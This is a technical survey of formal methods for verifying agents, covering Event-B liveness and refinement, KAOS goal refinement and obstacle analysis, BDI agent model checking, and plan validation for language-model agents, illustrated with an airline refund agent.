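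*A fairness-based refinement strategy to transform liveness properties in Event-B models* (Zhu, Butler and colleagues, 2023) stays within Event-B. Its conditions include relative deadlock-freeness, convergence in the relevant states, and explicit fairness assumptions, which the engineer replaces or strengthens from one model to the next. The paper illustrates the strategy with a protocol that resends lost messages, a problem close to the refund agent's. An early model of the agent might assume that payment eventually succeeds, and a later one would derive this from assumptions about retries and replies.

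### Tools, and the search for a variant

Many engineers have had to work without such checks. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025) reports that Hoang and Abrial's liveness obligations never became part of Rodin, the standard Event-B toolset. The paper offers an automatic check that searches the states of both machines for loops of new events and for places where the detailed machine blocks an event that the abstract one allows. If the check finds neither, both machines have finitely many states, and the abstract one is suitably deterministic, then every abstract run has a detailed counterpart. This is stricter than ordinary refinement. For example, if the specification offered a voucher or a transfer as separate events, a plan that always chose the transfer would fail the check.

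They tried the check on two existing case studies, and both contained new events that could run forever. In a model of railway interlocking, which keeps trains on conflicting routes apart, one event could repeat without changing anything. In a model of a dialysis machine, the event that sets the patient's values could always occur, so they changed the model to let it occur only once. This removes the loop but also prevents a nurse from making a second correction. A fairness assumption about the staff might have fitted the ward better. Two models, chosen because the tool could handle them, are weak evidence of how common such loops are, but they show that people can publish and reuse a refinement without noticing one.

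For engineers who prefer proof, *Formalising Liveness Properties in Event-B with the Reflexive EB4EB Framework* (2023) describes a way to generate the 2011 obligations automatically. EB4EB represents Event-B machines inside Event-B, so users can define new kinds of obligation for them. In *Automated transformation of Event-B machines into EB4EB deep instances* (2026), Sangoï, Aït-Ameur and colleagues report that users had to write one of the two forms of this representation by hand, and present a translator that produces it.

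Once the obligations are generated, the engineer must still find the variant. Ferrarotti and colleagues prove that if a machine converges, some refinement of it has a variant. In their construction, the refined machine first runs ahead on a copy of its variables until P holds, storing each state in a list, and then replays the list. The variant is the length of the list. *TREBL* (Schewe, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a richer temporal logic and drops an earlier restriction on machines with open choices. So a plan may be sound even if the engineer cannot find a variant. But the construction is little help in finding one, because it assumes the convergence that the engineer is trying to prove.

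### Goals reached with a certain probability

For many plans, we can't guarantee that a refund is eventually paid, only that it is paid with probability at least p. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Three attempts then all fail with probability 0.1³, so the agent gets a confirmed payment with probability 0.999. An airline that processes 1,000 refunds a day would hand about one a day to its staff after three failed attempts.

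If the number of attempts is unlimited, the probability that the first n all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The agent therefore succeeds with probability one, although a run in which every attempt fails remains possible in principle. Hoang and Abrial call this kind of claim a direct extension of their rules. Such a claim can replace a fairness assumption, but neither gives a deadline for success.

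The weak point is the assumption that attempts fail independently. If all failures come from outages that last longer than three quick attempts, the attempts succeed or fail together, and the probability of payment is 0.9 rather than 0.999. Each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success in either case, so the airline cannot determine which figure applies from the provider's success rate per call. It needs data on how failures cluster, or it can space the attempts hours apart, which makes independence more plausible but keeps the customer waiting longer.

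## Splitting a goal into subgoals and checking that none is missing

The abstract refund machine has only one event, because its goal concerns one customer and one sum. Suppose the airline's goal is that every passenger on a cancelled flight gets either another flight or their money back. The airline has to split this goal and give each part to an agent that can achieve it. If the split leaves something out, passengers may be stranded even when every agent meets its specification. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), which van Lamsweerde helped develop, includes ways to find such gaps before anyone designs a plan.

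A KAOS model is a graph of goals. An *AND-refinement* links a goal to a set of subgoals that together achieve it, and an *OR-refinement* links it to alternative sets. Engineers find subgoals by asking how to achieve a goal, and parent goals by asking why anyone wants it. They stop splitting when a single agent can take responsibility for each subgoal. A subgoal assigned to the software is called a requirement, and one assigned to any other agent is called an expectation. Engineers can do this with diagrams and plain sentences, and write formulas only for the critical parts.

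### Three conditions for a correct split

Given the domain properties Dom, subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ correctly refine a goal G if they meet three conditions:

- Completeness: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G
- Consistency: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false
- Minimality: for each i, {all the subgoals except Gᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G

The sign ⊨ means that every history satisfying the left side also satisfies the right side, and ⊭ means that at least one history satisfies the left side but not the right. Completeness means that the goal cannot fail if all the subgoals hold, and minimality means that it can fail if any one of them is dropped. In the refund case, adding "the agent sends a confirmation" as a subgoal of "the customer has the money" would violate minimality, because the money arrives without it. It belongs under a different goal, such as keeping the customer informed.

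Consistency requires only that some history satisfies all the subgoals. Suppose one subgoal is to issue a refund within an hour of cancellation and another is to make no payment before the next day's fraud check. Both hold in a history where nobody cancels, so they count as consistent. KAOS treats this fault separately, calling goals *divergent* if some *boundary condition* can occur and they contradict each other whenever it does. Here the boundary condition is that a flight gets cancelled.

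### Patterns that engineers prove once

Proving completeness from scratch for every goal is tedious. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) presents common ways of splitting a goal as patterns, which an engineer can reuse without repeating the proof. In the patterns' notation, P ⇒ Q means whenever P holds, Q holds too. ◇Q means Q holds now or later. P W Q, read "P unless Q", means P stays true until Q becomes true, or forever if Q never does.

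The *milestone* pattern splits P ⇒ ◇Q by adding an intermediate state R:

- P ⇒ ◇R
- R ⇒ ◇Q

For a refund, R could be "the provider has accepted the order". The *case* pattern splits the same goal into three subgoals:

- P ∧ R ⇒ ◇Q
- P ⇒ ◇R
- P ⇒ P W Q

The first subgoal covers the case in which R holds, and the second guarantees that this case arises. The third keeps P true unless Q becomes true. Van Lamsweerde proves in eleven lines that the three subgoals together achieve the goal. In words, the third subgoal means that either Q eventually becomes true, which meets the goal, or P stays true forever. If P stays true forever, R becomes true at some point by the second subgoal. P still holds at that point, so Q follows by the first subgoal.

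### The train that does not wait

The standard illustration is a railway line made up of blocks, each with its own signal. The goal is that a train on block b eventually reaches the next block:

On(b) ⇒ ◇On(b+1)

Two subgoals come naturally to mind:

- Progress when the signal is go: On(b) ∧ Go(b+1) ⇒ ◇On(b+1)
- Signal set to go: On(b) ⇒ ◇Go(b+1)

These look sufficient, since the signal will turn to go and a train with a go signal moves on. They match the first two subgoals of the case pattern, with On(b) as P, Go(b+1) as R and On(b+1) as Q. But the pattern has a third subgoal, which here is

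On(b) ⇒ On(b) W On(b+1)

The train must wait on its block until it moves to the next one. Without this subgoal, a train on block 5 could go back to block 4 while the signal for block 6 is red. If it keeps shuttling between blocks 4 and 5, and the signal for block 6 is green only while the train is on block 4, both original subgoals hold, but the train never reaches block 6.

The missing subgoal is easy to overlook because people take it for granted that a train waits, but for software it has to be stated. Suppose the refund agent pays whenever a case is open and the provider is up, and the provider comes back up every morning. The customer may still never be paid if another program closes idle cases at midnight. The missing subgoal is that the case stays open until the customer has the money. A language-model agent that divides its task into sub-plans can omit the same kind of subgoal.

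### A prover, a pattern or a solver

An engineer can also check a split with a theorem prover for temporal logic, such as STeP. Van Lamsweerde considers this a heavyweight option because operating the prover takes an expert and a failed proof gives little indication of what is missing.

A SAT solver, which searches for a way to make a logical formula true, is better at finding gaps. The FAUST tool uses one to look for a history that satisfies

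G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

In such a history, every subgoal holds but the goal fails. For the incomplete train example, the tool found one in which the train returns to the previous block. To keep the search finite, the engineer must choose specific trains and blocks and set a maximum history length. Finding no counterexample therefore does not prove that the split is complete, because the gap might appear only with a third train or a longer history. The solver is most useful on early drafts, where gaps are likely.

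Once somebody has proved a pattern, an engineer can apply it without an expert, and a partial match shows which subgoal is missing. Several patterns may match the same draft, and the engineer can then compare them for cost or safety. But a catalogue contains only the splits that somebody has included, so a good refinement may match none of them. All three methods also assume that the domain properties in Dom are true, so none can detect a false one.

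### Whether an agent can do what its subgoal demands

A complete split is useless if some subgoal is beyond the agent responsible for it. A goal is *realisable* by an agent if some transition system, meaning a set of starting states and permitted steps, has exactly the runs that the goal allows. It may use only variables that the agent monitors or controls. Van Lamsweerde lists five reasons why a goal may fail this test, each of which could affect the refund agent:

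| Reason | A subgoal the refund agent cannot realise |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot monitor something the goal depends on | Pay only into accounts that are still open |
| The agent cannot control something the goal constrains | Raise the customer's balance by 120 euros |
| The goal depends on the future | Issue a voucher if the provider will be down tomorrow |
| Some circumstances make the goal impossible | Pay within an hour, but never while the provider is down |
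| The goal has no deadline | Pay eventually |

The last reason applies because a transition system determines only which steps may come next, so it cannot rule out a run in which the agent puts off a promised step forever. KAOS therefore leads to the same advice as Jackson's, which is to give every promise a deadline.

Other patterns repair unrealisable goals. If the agent cannot monitor a condition, the engineer replaces it with an "image" that the agent can monitor and adds an *accuracy* subgoal that the two always agree. For the refund agent, the provider's ledger could be the image of the customer's balance, and the accuracy subgoal would be that the ledger shows the transfer exactly when the customer has the money.

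### From goals to operations

Once each requirement has an agent, the engineer turns it into conditions on the agent's operations. KAOS separates what an operation does from when the agent may or must perform it. Van Lamsweerde's example is an operation that opens a train's doors, so the doors are closed before it and open after it. The goals then add three conditions:

- For keeping the doors closed in motion, a required precondition: the measured speed is 0.
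- For safe entry and exit, a required precondition: the train is at a platform.
- For avoiding delay, a trigger: the train has just stopped.

An agent may perform an operation only when all the preconditions hold, and must perform it as soon as a trigger holds. These requirements can conflict, so KAOS has a consistency rule that whenever a trigger and the operation's own starting condition hold, every required precondition must hold too. The door example obeys this rule only if trains never stop between platforms. If a train stops at a red signal in a tunnel, the trigger requires its doors to open, but the second precondition forbids it. Adding "at a platform" to the trigger would remove the conflict.

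The conditions on operations must also be complete, consistent and minimal with respect to the goal. Minimality has a different meaning here. The goal must entail every condition, so that the conditions restrict the agent no more than the goal does. One goal may produce both a duty and a prohibition. For example, if the goal is that the signal for an occupied block must not show go in the next state, a train on the block triggers the operation that sets the signal to stop. The operation that sets it to go has the required precondition that no train is on the block.

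### Obstacles, and the landing at Warsaw

First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic, and *obstacle analysis* is a systematic way to look for what could defeat them. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G and Dom ⊭ ¬O

and the environment can actually bring O about. The first formula means that O defeats the goal, and the second that the known domain properties do not rule O out. To find obstacles, the engineer negates the goal, or an assumption behind it, and works backwards through the domain properties to conditions that would make the negation true.

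Van Lamsweerde applies this to the 1993 landing at Warsaw, where the pilot of an Airbus A320 could not engage reverse thrust on a wet runway. In simplified form, the goal was that the software enables reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the accuracy pattern splits this into three subgoals:

- When the sensor reports that the wheels are turning, the software enables reverse thrust.
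- The sensor reports that the wheels are turning exactly when they are.
- The wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The split is complete, because the three statements together entail the goal. To test the third one, the engineer assumes that it fails:

◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

Next, the engineer lists what has to be true for the wheels to turn. They must be out, they must not be broken, and the aircraft must not be aquaplaning, which means sliding on a film of water. From the last of these it follows that aquaplaning stops the wheels turning, which gives the obstacle

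◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

Rain can bring this about, which meets the last condition for an obstacle.

This derivation is only weak evidence that obstacle analysis would have prevented the accident. It was written with the accident in mind, and it works only if somebody thinks of aquaplaning, in which case they might have doubted the assumption anyway. The braking logic was also only one of several causes, and in *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde writes only that the incident "might have resulted" from the wrong domain property. Obstacle analysis does, however, provide a routine for questioning every assumption, including ones that seem obvious.

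The same essay applies the technique to an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning can also raise the engine speed, and the handbrake would then release even though the driver does not want to start moving.

When the engineer finds a likely and serious obstacle, they change the model. For the landing, one suggestion is to enable reverse thrust when sensors detect the aircraft's weight on the ground. This adds the assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down hard enough to register, but the aircraft at Warsaw had touched down very lightly, so the engineer must also look for obstacles to the new subgoal. In the refund case, the airline could weaken the goal to "paid or handed to a person", or restore it by asking for a new account number when a transfer bounces.

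Some obstacles are deliberate, and KAOS represents these by modelling an attacker with goals of its own. In an online banking example, the attacker wants both the number and the PIN of somebody's account. One plan is to try many PINs on one account, which banks prevent. The other is to try one PIN on many account numbers, which van Lamsweerde notes corresponds to a real attack.

### Complete relative to what somebody has written down

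A set of obstacles is *domain-complete* if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Other things can still go wrong, because Dom contains only the properties that somebody has identified, and some of them may be false. Suppose the engineers at Warsaw had put "the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway" into Dom. The real obstacle, an aircraft moving while its wheels stand still, would then have contradicted Dom, and the second formula in the definition would have ruled it out as impossible.

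Goals have the same limitation. Van Lamsweerde calls a set of requirements complete if, together with the expectations and domain properties, it entails all *identified* goals, so a goal that nobody has identified cannot cause a proof to fail. For instance, a refund plan may be complete for the goal "the customer has the 120 euros back" and still pay a customer who has already reversed the original card payment. Somebody has to notice that the airline also wants to avoid refunding people twice.

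Asking why a known goal is needed can uncover such goals. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* describes a case study of train control for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. One goal was that trains never enter a closed gate. Asking why led to a higher goal, that no train runs onto a switch (a junction of tracks) in the wrong position. Applying a refinement pattern to this higher goal then revealed a second subgoal, that the gate is closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position. Without it, a train could stop at every closed gate and still run onto a wrongly set switch. However, this technique starts from goals already in the model, so it may miss goals unrelated to them.

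### Turning goal models into Event-B machines

A KAOS model ends with requirements on individual agents, while an Event-B development starts with an abstract machine. Several groups have tried to connect the two so that a chain of proofs could link a high-level goal to code.

Ordinary Event-B has guards but no equivalent of a KAOS trigger, so *From Goal-Oriented Requirements to Event-B Specifications* (Aziz, Arenas and colleagues) uses an extension with triggered events. A goal to be achieved in the next state becomes an event that must occur next. A goal with a deadline becomes an event that must occur within a certain number of events, even if the deadline was in minutes, because each event counts as one unit of time. A third pattern covers goals without a deadline.

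The test case for the patterns was a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must start when the water is high and stop when the water is low. If methane appears, the pump must stop and an alarm bell must ring immediately. The Rodin toolset proved all five proof obligations for the invariants, and the model checker ProB confirmed that the model meets the four requirements. The patterns supplied only the events for the system's responses to water and methane. The designers had to add the starting state, the events for rising water, falling water and methane leaks, and an argument that all the deadlines can be met.

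The added events describe the mine, so they are domain assumptions too, and a mistake in them can go unnoticed. In the machine as printed, the event in which the water rises from normal to high sets the variable for *low* water. This may be a misprint, but it means the water is never high and the pump never starts. All four requirements still hold, because the one about high water never applies.

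Ponsard and Devroey's *Generating High-Level Event-B System Models from KAOS Requirements Models* uses the same mine but gives each KAOS agent its own machine, containing the variables that the agent monitors or controls. Their prototype generates these machines, but an engineer must add the requirements by hand. The approach helps more with safety than with liveness. Goals to keep a condition true become invariants. Requirements to achieve a condition have no direct support, although a model checker can test higher-level goals of this kind.

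*An Event-B formalization of KAOS goal refinement patterns* proposes to express the goal model itself in Event-B, building it step by step with the refinement patterns. Event-B's tools can then be used to check how goals are split into subgoals.

SysML/KAOS, which combines KAOS goals with a notation for systems engineering, follows a similar idea. Each level of the goal graph becomes a component of the formal model, and each goal becomes an event. Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018), in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, list the proof obligations for splitting a goal G into G₁ and G₂. In all cases, the guard of an event that can start the work must imply the guard of G. The other obligations depend on the type of split:

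| Split | Further obligations |
|---|---|
| AND | The postconditions of G₁ and G₂ together imply that of G |
| OR | Each postcondition implies that of G, and achieving either subgoal disables the other |
| Milestone | The postcondition of G₂ implies that of G, and once G₁ is achieved, G₂ eventually becomes possible |

If the alternatives are a bank transfer and a voucher, the OR obligations prevent the customer from receiving both. The milestone obligations are weaker than the KAOS pattern because they require only that G₂ becomes possible, not that it happens. According to *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (2017), a functional goal means that its target condition will hold "sooner-or-later". To prove this for a milestone split, an engineer would also need a fairness assumption or a variant.

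The original translation produces little more than a skeleton. *Formal Representation of SysML/KAOS Domain Model (Complete Version)* (2017) shows the result for the top-level goal of extending an aircraft's landing gear. The headings for constants, variables and the invariant are empty, and the body of the only event contains just a comment. Tueno Fotso and colleagues therefore added a language for describing the domain, and a tool generates much of the missing structure from these descriptions.

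Even so, Tueno Fotso (2019) concludes in *Towards a tooled and proven formal requirements engineering approach* that experts still have to write the event bodies and logical formulas by hand and carry out the verification and validation, all of which takes time. The formulas include the gluing invariants. Under one of these in the landing-gear model, the gear counts as retracted if at least one of its three sets of wheels is retracted. This is sensible for an aircraft about to land, but an engineer who knows about landing gear has to make that choice.

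## Proofs about agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

Some agent programs store their beliefs and goals as formulas in a database, so an engineer can prove statements about them as about any other variable. Most of these programs follow the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The programmer also writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body of actions. In a refund agent, the new goal "refund this booking" could trigger a plan whose guard requires the agent to believe a refund is due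 and whose body orders the payment.

### An agent that buys two books

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduces GOAL, a small agent language, and rules for proving GOAL programs correct. A GOAL agent has a belief base, a goal base and a set of actions, each of which it may choose when its beliefs and goals meet that action's condition. The agent drops a goal when it believes it has achieved it (*blind commitment*). It may try its actions in any order, subject to weak fairness, and trying an impossible action changes nothing.

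The example agent has the goal of buying two books online: Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (T) and Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (I).

| Action | When the agent may choose it |
|---|---|
| Go to the shop's main page | It is on the user's home page or the cart page and still has a book to buy |
| Search for a book | It is on the main page and the book is wanted but not in the cart |
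| Put a book in the cart | It is on the page of a wanted book |
| Pay | A wanted book is in the cart |

The user of the language has to supply axioms about these actions. Some specify when an action is possible (paying works only on the cart page), and others specify its effects (paying makes the agent believe it has bought the books in the cart, and returns the agent to the main page). *Frame axioms* specify what an action does not change. For example, searching does not empty the cart.

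The proofs use *Hoare triples*. {φ} b {ψ} means that if φ holds before the agent attempts action b, ψ holds afterwards. Three relations build on them:

- φ **unless** ψ: for every action b, {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}.
- φ **ensures** ψ: the same, and for at least one action b, {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.
- φ **leads to** ψ: a chain of "ensures" steps takes the agent from φ to ψ, whichever way it branches.

"Ensures" works because φ stays true until ψ does, and fairness means that the agent eventually attempts the action that brings ψ about. The engineer checks each action in the program text once and never has to consider whole runs. The proof for the shopping agent has seven such steps:

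1. From the home page, with both books wanted and neither in the cart, the agent reaches the main page.
2. It reaches the page of one of the books, say T. (The other case is symmetrical.)
3. It puts T in the cart and sees the cart page.
4. It returns to the main page, with T either bought or still in the cart.
5. It reaches the page of I.
6. It puts I in the cart and sees the cart page.
7. It believes that it has bought both books.

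De Boer and colleagues work through the first step and leave the others to the reader. The seventh step fails for the program as printed. On the cart page, the agent may pay, but it may also go to the main page because it still has a book to buy. If it goes there with both books in the cart, it gets stuck. It cannot search, since neither book is missing from the cart, and it cannot pay, since no action leads back to the cart page. Fairness does not help, because paying is no longer possible. The engineer could repair the program by letting the agent go to the main page only from the home page, so that it pays for each book separately.

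The proof rules are unaffected, but the example is a good reason to have a machine check every case. Even a repaired proof would show only that the agent believes it has bought the books, because the axioms for paying describe only a change in the belief base. If the shop declined the card and the agent recorded a purchase anyway, blind commitment would make it drop the goal.

### Beliefs in place of outcomes

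Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, make a method out of this limitation. Writing □ for "always" and B for "the agent believes", they replace the usual safety and liveness properties as follows:

□¬bad becomes □B¬bad

◇good becomes ◇B good

Their reason is that nobody can model the real world faithfully enough. It is continuous and unpredictable, and any model of it contains simplifications deep in the code that the people relying on the result may never see. They also regard the agent as a replacement for a human pilot or operator, and it is natural to ask whether a person in that role made the right decisions given the information available. They acknowledge that the guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

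They describe the new safety property in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker than the formula. A refund agent that keeps no record of its payments believes neither that it has paid twice nor that it hasn't, so it satisfies the description but not the formula.

The checking uses AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program. Whenever new information could arrive, AJPF tries every combination of inputs from a list the engineer has drawn up. This list is the only model of the world, and statements about the world are added afterwards as explicit premises. For example, suppose AJPF shows that the refund agent eventually believes the customer has the money. If we add the premise that this belief is true whenever the agent holds it, we can conclude that the customer eventually has the money. The premise is an accuracy subgoal in the KAOS sense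 and has to be justified by other means.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cars

In the simplest of Dennis and colleagues' three scenarios, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also verified that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues assume that its sensors are correct, its motors are correct, and the person stays in one place. An automatic prover then completes the argument. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

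A second robot lifts the rubble. One version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear. AJPF can show that if this robot is told where the person is, it will eventually form the intention to free them, unless it already believes they are free. AJPF cannot show that the robot will ever believe the person is free, because the sensors may never report that the person is clear.

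The satellite scenario is better evidence, because the programmers had not written the code with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one of its thrusters fails. The team had already tested the software in simulation, with an extra program inserting hardware faults, and on physical satellite models. Model checking still turned up cases that the plans did not cover, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, and the programmers added plans for them. Dennis and colleagues report state counts and run times for this scenario only, measured on a laptop:

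| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| If any thruster may fail, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If only one particular thruster may fail and repairs always work, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
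| The leader eventually believes that the satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Whenever the leader believes the satellites form a square, it later believes they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The third row is limited to one thruster because adding conditions for the other two made the problem too large.

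The liveness results also depend on strong premises. The result for the leader's line assumes that every satellite the leader instructs eventually reports being in position. The program then has little to do except instruct all four satellites and draw the conclusion from their reports. A result like this can catch a leader that fails to instruct a satellite, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the satellites get into formation.

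The third scenario is a car with adaptive cruise control. Another group had already supplied the missing half of the argument by proving, from equations of motion, that cars following certain rules do not collide. AJPF verified that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front, and changes lane only when it believes that is safe. This is the stronger kind of belief property because the agent must positively believe an action is safe before taking it. The two proofs can be combined as long as the software computes "safe" correctly. If the formula left out the distance a car covers while its driver or software reacts, every property verified for the agent would still hold, but cars could crash.

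### Goals reached although agents fail

Event-B models can include the outcome that agents are meant to achieve. *Formal Goal-Oriented Development of Resilient Multi-Agent Systems in Event-B* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) presents specification and refinement patterns that guarantee that a system reaches its goals even if some of its agents fail, and applies them to a team of robots.

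No proof can guarantee that the robots achieve their goal whatever fails, since they might all break down at once. A minimal model shows what we must assume to prove that they achieve it despite some failures. In the model, several robots share one goal. The variable *working* counts the robots that still function, which is at least one at the start, and *done* records whether they have achieved the goal.

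| Event | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | done = false and working > 1 | working := working − 1 |
| Finish | done = false and working > 0 | done := true |

The variant can be the number of working robots until the goal is achieved, and 0 after that. Both events lower the variant, and *Finish* can occur at any time until the goal is achieved, so *done* eventually becomes true by the liveness rule for Event-B.

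The guard of *Fail* contains the assumption that the last robot never breaks down. If the guard had working > 0 instead, the number of working robots could reach 0 and the model would deadlock with the goal unachieved. *Finish* adds the assumptions that any surviving robot can do the job and that somebody or something notices a failure and reassigns the work. The model has no repairs, so it has no run in which robots break down and recover forever. A repair event would raise the variant, so the engineer would need a fairness assumption or a limit on the number of failures. In *Pattern-Based Goal-Oriented Development of Fault-Tolerant MAS in Event-B*, Vistbakka and Troubitsyna (2020) use a warehouse example and likewise hold that developers have to add fault-tolerance mechanisms to keep goals reachable, because agents may fail.

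The Event-B approach therefore needs as many assumptions about the world as the satellite proofs do. Dennis and colleagues would object that a guard among dozens of events is easy to miss, whereas a premise is stated in the theorem itself, and that is a fair point about readability. But the Event-B theorem is about the goal rather than a belief, and a reviewer can find all of its assumptions in the model.

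### Validating a single plan

For some purposes, it is enough to verify the plan an agent has produced. Automated planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, are complicated programs, so their users check the resulting plans with a simpler program called a *plan validator*. VAL, the standard validator for plans with timed actions, is itself a complicated C++ program. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, built a validator and proved it correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

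They begin with a definition. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and actions with conditions and effects. A plan lists actions with their starting times and durations. To see whether it is valid, one goes through every moment at which an action starts or ends and checks four things:

- The conditions for starting or ending those actions hold.
- The conditions that other actions need throughout their duration hold as well. (A lift, for example, may move only while its door is closed.)
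- No two actions that start or end at that moment interfere with each other.
- The next state follows from the effects of those actions.

The plan is valid if the last state satisfies the goal. Abdulaziz and Koller turned this definition into a program by stepwise refinement and proved that the program accepts exactly the valid plans. On plans that two planners generated for competition problems, its verdicts always agreed with VAL's. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second. VAL needs a tolerance setting for comparing times, and it rejects valid plans if the user sets the tolerance too high. The program doesn't need this setting. The parser that reads the input files hasn't been proved correct, so a misread file could still lead to a wrong verdict.

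A validator can check a plan from any source, including a language model. But the plan must be a fixed timetable in which every action has its stated effect. For example, a plan to "order the payment" is valid if, in the planning problem, ordering a payment gives the customer the money. Such a timetable can't represent retries or lost replies, so an agent that has to deal with them needs the kind of proof described earlier.

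### Larger agents, and agents that change

The clearest evidence of how far agent model checking can scale comes from vGOAL, a language based on GOAL. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) used it to model three robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse, compete for space and sometimes fail. When each robot had one delivery, all of the same kind, the model had 1,799 states and took about a minute and a half to build and check. With three deliveries each, of only two kinds, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours, most of which was spent building the model.

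Besides checking that batteries and positions stay safe, they verified that the robots can finish their deliveries, meaning that at least one run without errors completes them. They could not prove that the robots always finish, because the model includes errors that put a robot out of action.

Yang and Holvoet also provide a shortcut that breaks the largest problem into eleven smaller ones, some with a single robot and some with one delivery per robot. Checking all eleven took about 25 minutes. Any error found this way is also in the full system, but the shortcut can miss errors, such as those that arise when three robots interact over several deliveries.

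The speed of other tools depends on what they check. Yang and Holvoet cite a comparison in which the model checker SPIN took 65 seconds to check a property that took AJPF nine hours. But SPIN works on a translation of the agent's program, so its users have to trust the translation, while AJPF runs the program itself. Yang and Holvoet also say that case studies in this field have remained relatively simple and conceptual.

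Faster computers would shorten these times, but the method would still not fit a language-model agent, which lacks the explicit beliefs, goals and plans that the proofs refer to. Its context may contain both "refund sent" and "refund failed", and no rule determines which it believes. An engineer can list the few reports about thrusters and positions that a satellite might receive, but not everything a customer might write in an email.

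One way around this is to keep the decision-making part small. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a robot in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and machine learning is confined to narrow functions such as recognising objects. In their example, a rover takes radiation readings in a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why it can't go to a certain waypoint, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule forbids it. They had not yet built the system, so the paper provides no evidence of what resources such a design needs or how well it performs.

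An airline could divide its refund agent the same way. A language model would read the emails and record whether a refund is due, and a short BDI program would decide whether to pay. AJPF could then verify that the program pays only when it believes a refund is due. The proof would not cover the language model, so it would not show that this belief is true.

Verification is also harder when agents revise their own plans. Stringer and colleagues consider a Mars rover that finds its usual route blocked, uses an automated planner to find another, and may learn a new description of what its actions do. They assume that the changed agent needs verifying again, and note that nobody can currently verify the learning algorithms directly. If a check takes an hour, as two of the satellite checks did, the rover has to wait or drive on with an unverified plan. Stringer and colleagues suggest that some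 replacements may not need a new check, but leave the conditions for later research. One condition, from refinement theory, is that the new action meets the old one's contract. A detour that reaches the same waypoint but takes longer meets this condition only if the old contract includes no guarantee about time.

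## Experiments on checking the plans of language-model agents

A language model can write its plan as a program before it acts, and engineers know how to check programs. They check the plan rather than the model because a neural network's weights come from training, not from refining a specification, and no known invariant connects those weights to a requirement such as "pay each refund once". A proof about the plan holds whichever model wrote it, but it applies to the agent's behavior only as far as the agent follows the plan.

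Most of the systems tested so far check a finished plan in one step, without the chain of increasingly detailed models used in Event-B. Their designers usually use "refining" to mean that the language model rewrites the plan after an error message.

### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Soteria, the system He and colleagues built, represents each plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of a procedure and whose edges are steps between them. Each step has a guard, as an Event-B event does, and makes at most one tool call. A plan ends in an accepting state if the task is done, or in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue. The refund machine, with its *stage* variable, had much the same form.

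In their main example, a customer asks an agent to cancel reservation RES123. The airline has two rules. The agent must first check that nobody has flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Read the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
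| Check rules | None | Cancel if at most 24 hours, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan ignores the first rule, so a passenger who booked in the morning and flew at noon could cancel in the evening.

Soteria translates the plan and the rules into formulas, and Dafny checks tool preconditions, progress and policy. The progress check requires every stage to be reachable and, at every stage with guards, at least one guard to be true. For example, the guards "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover all cases, so one of them is always true.

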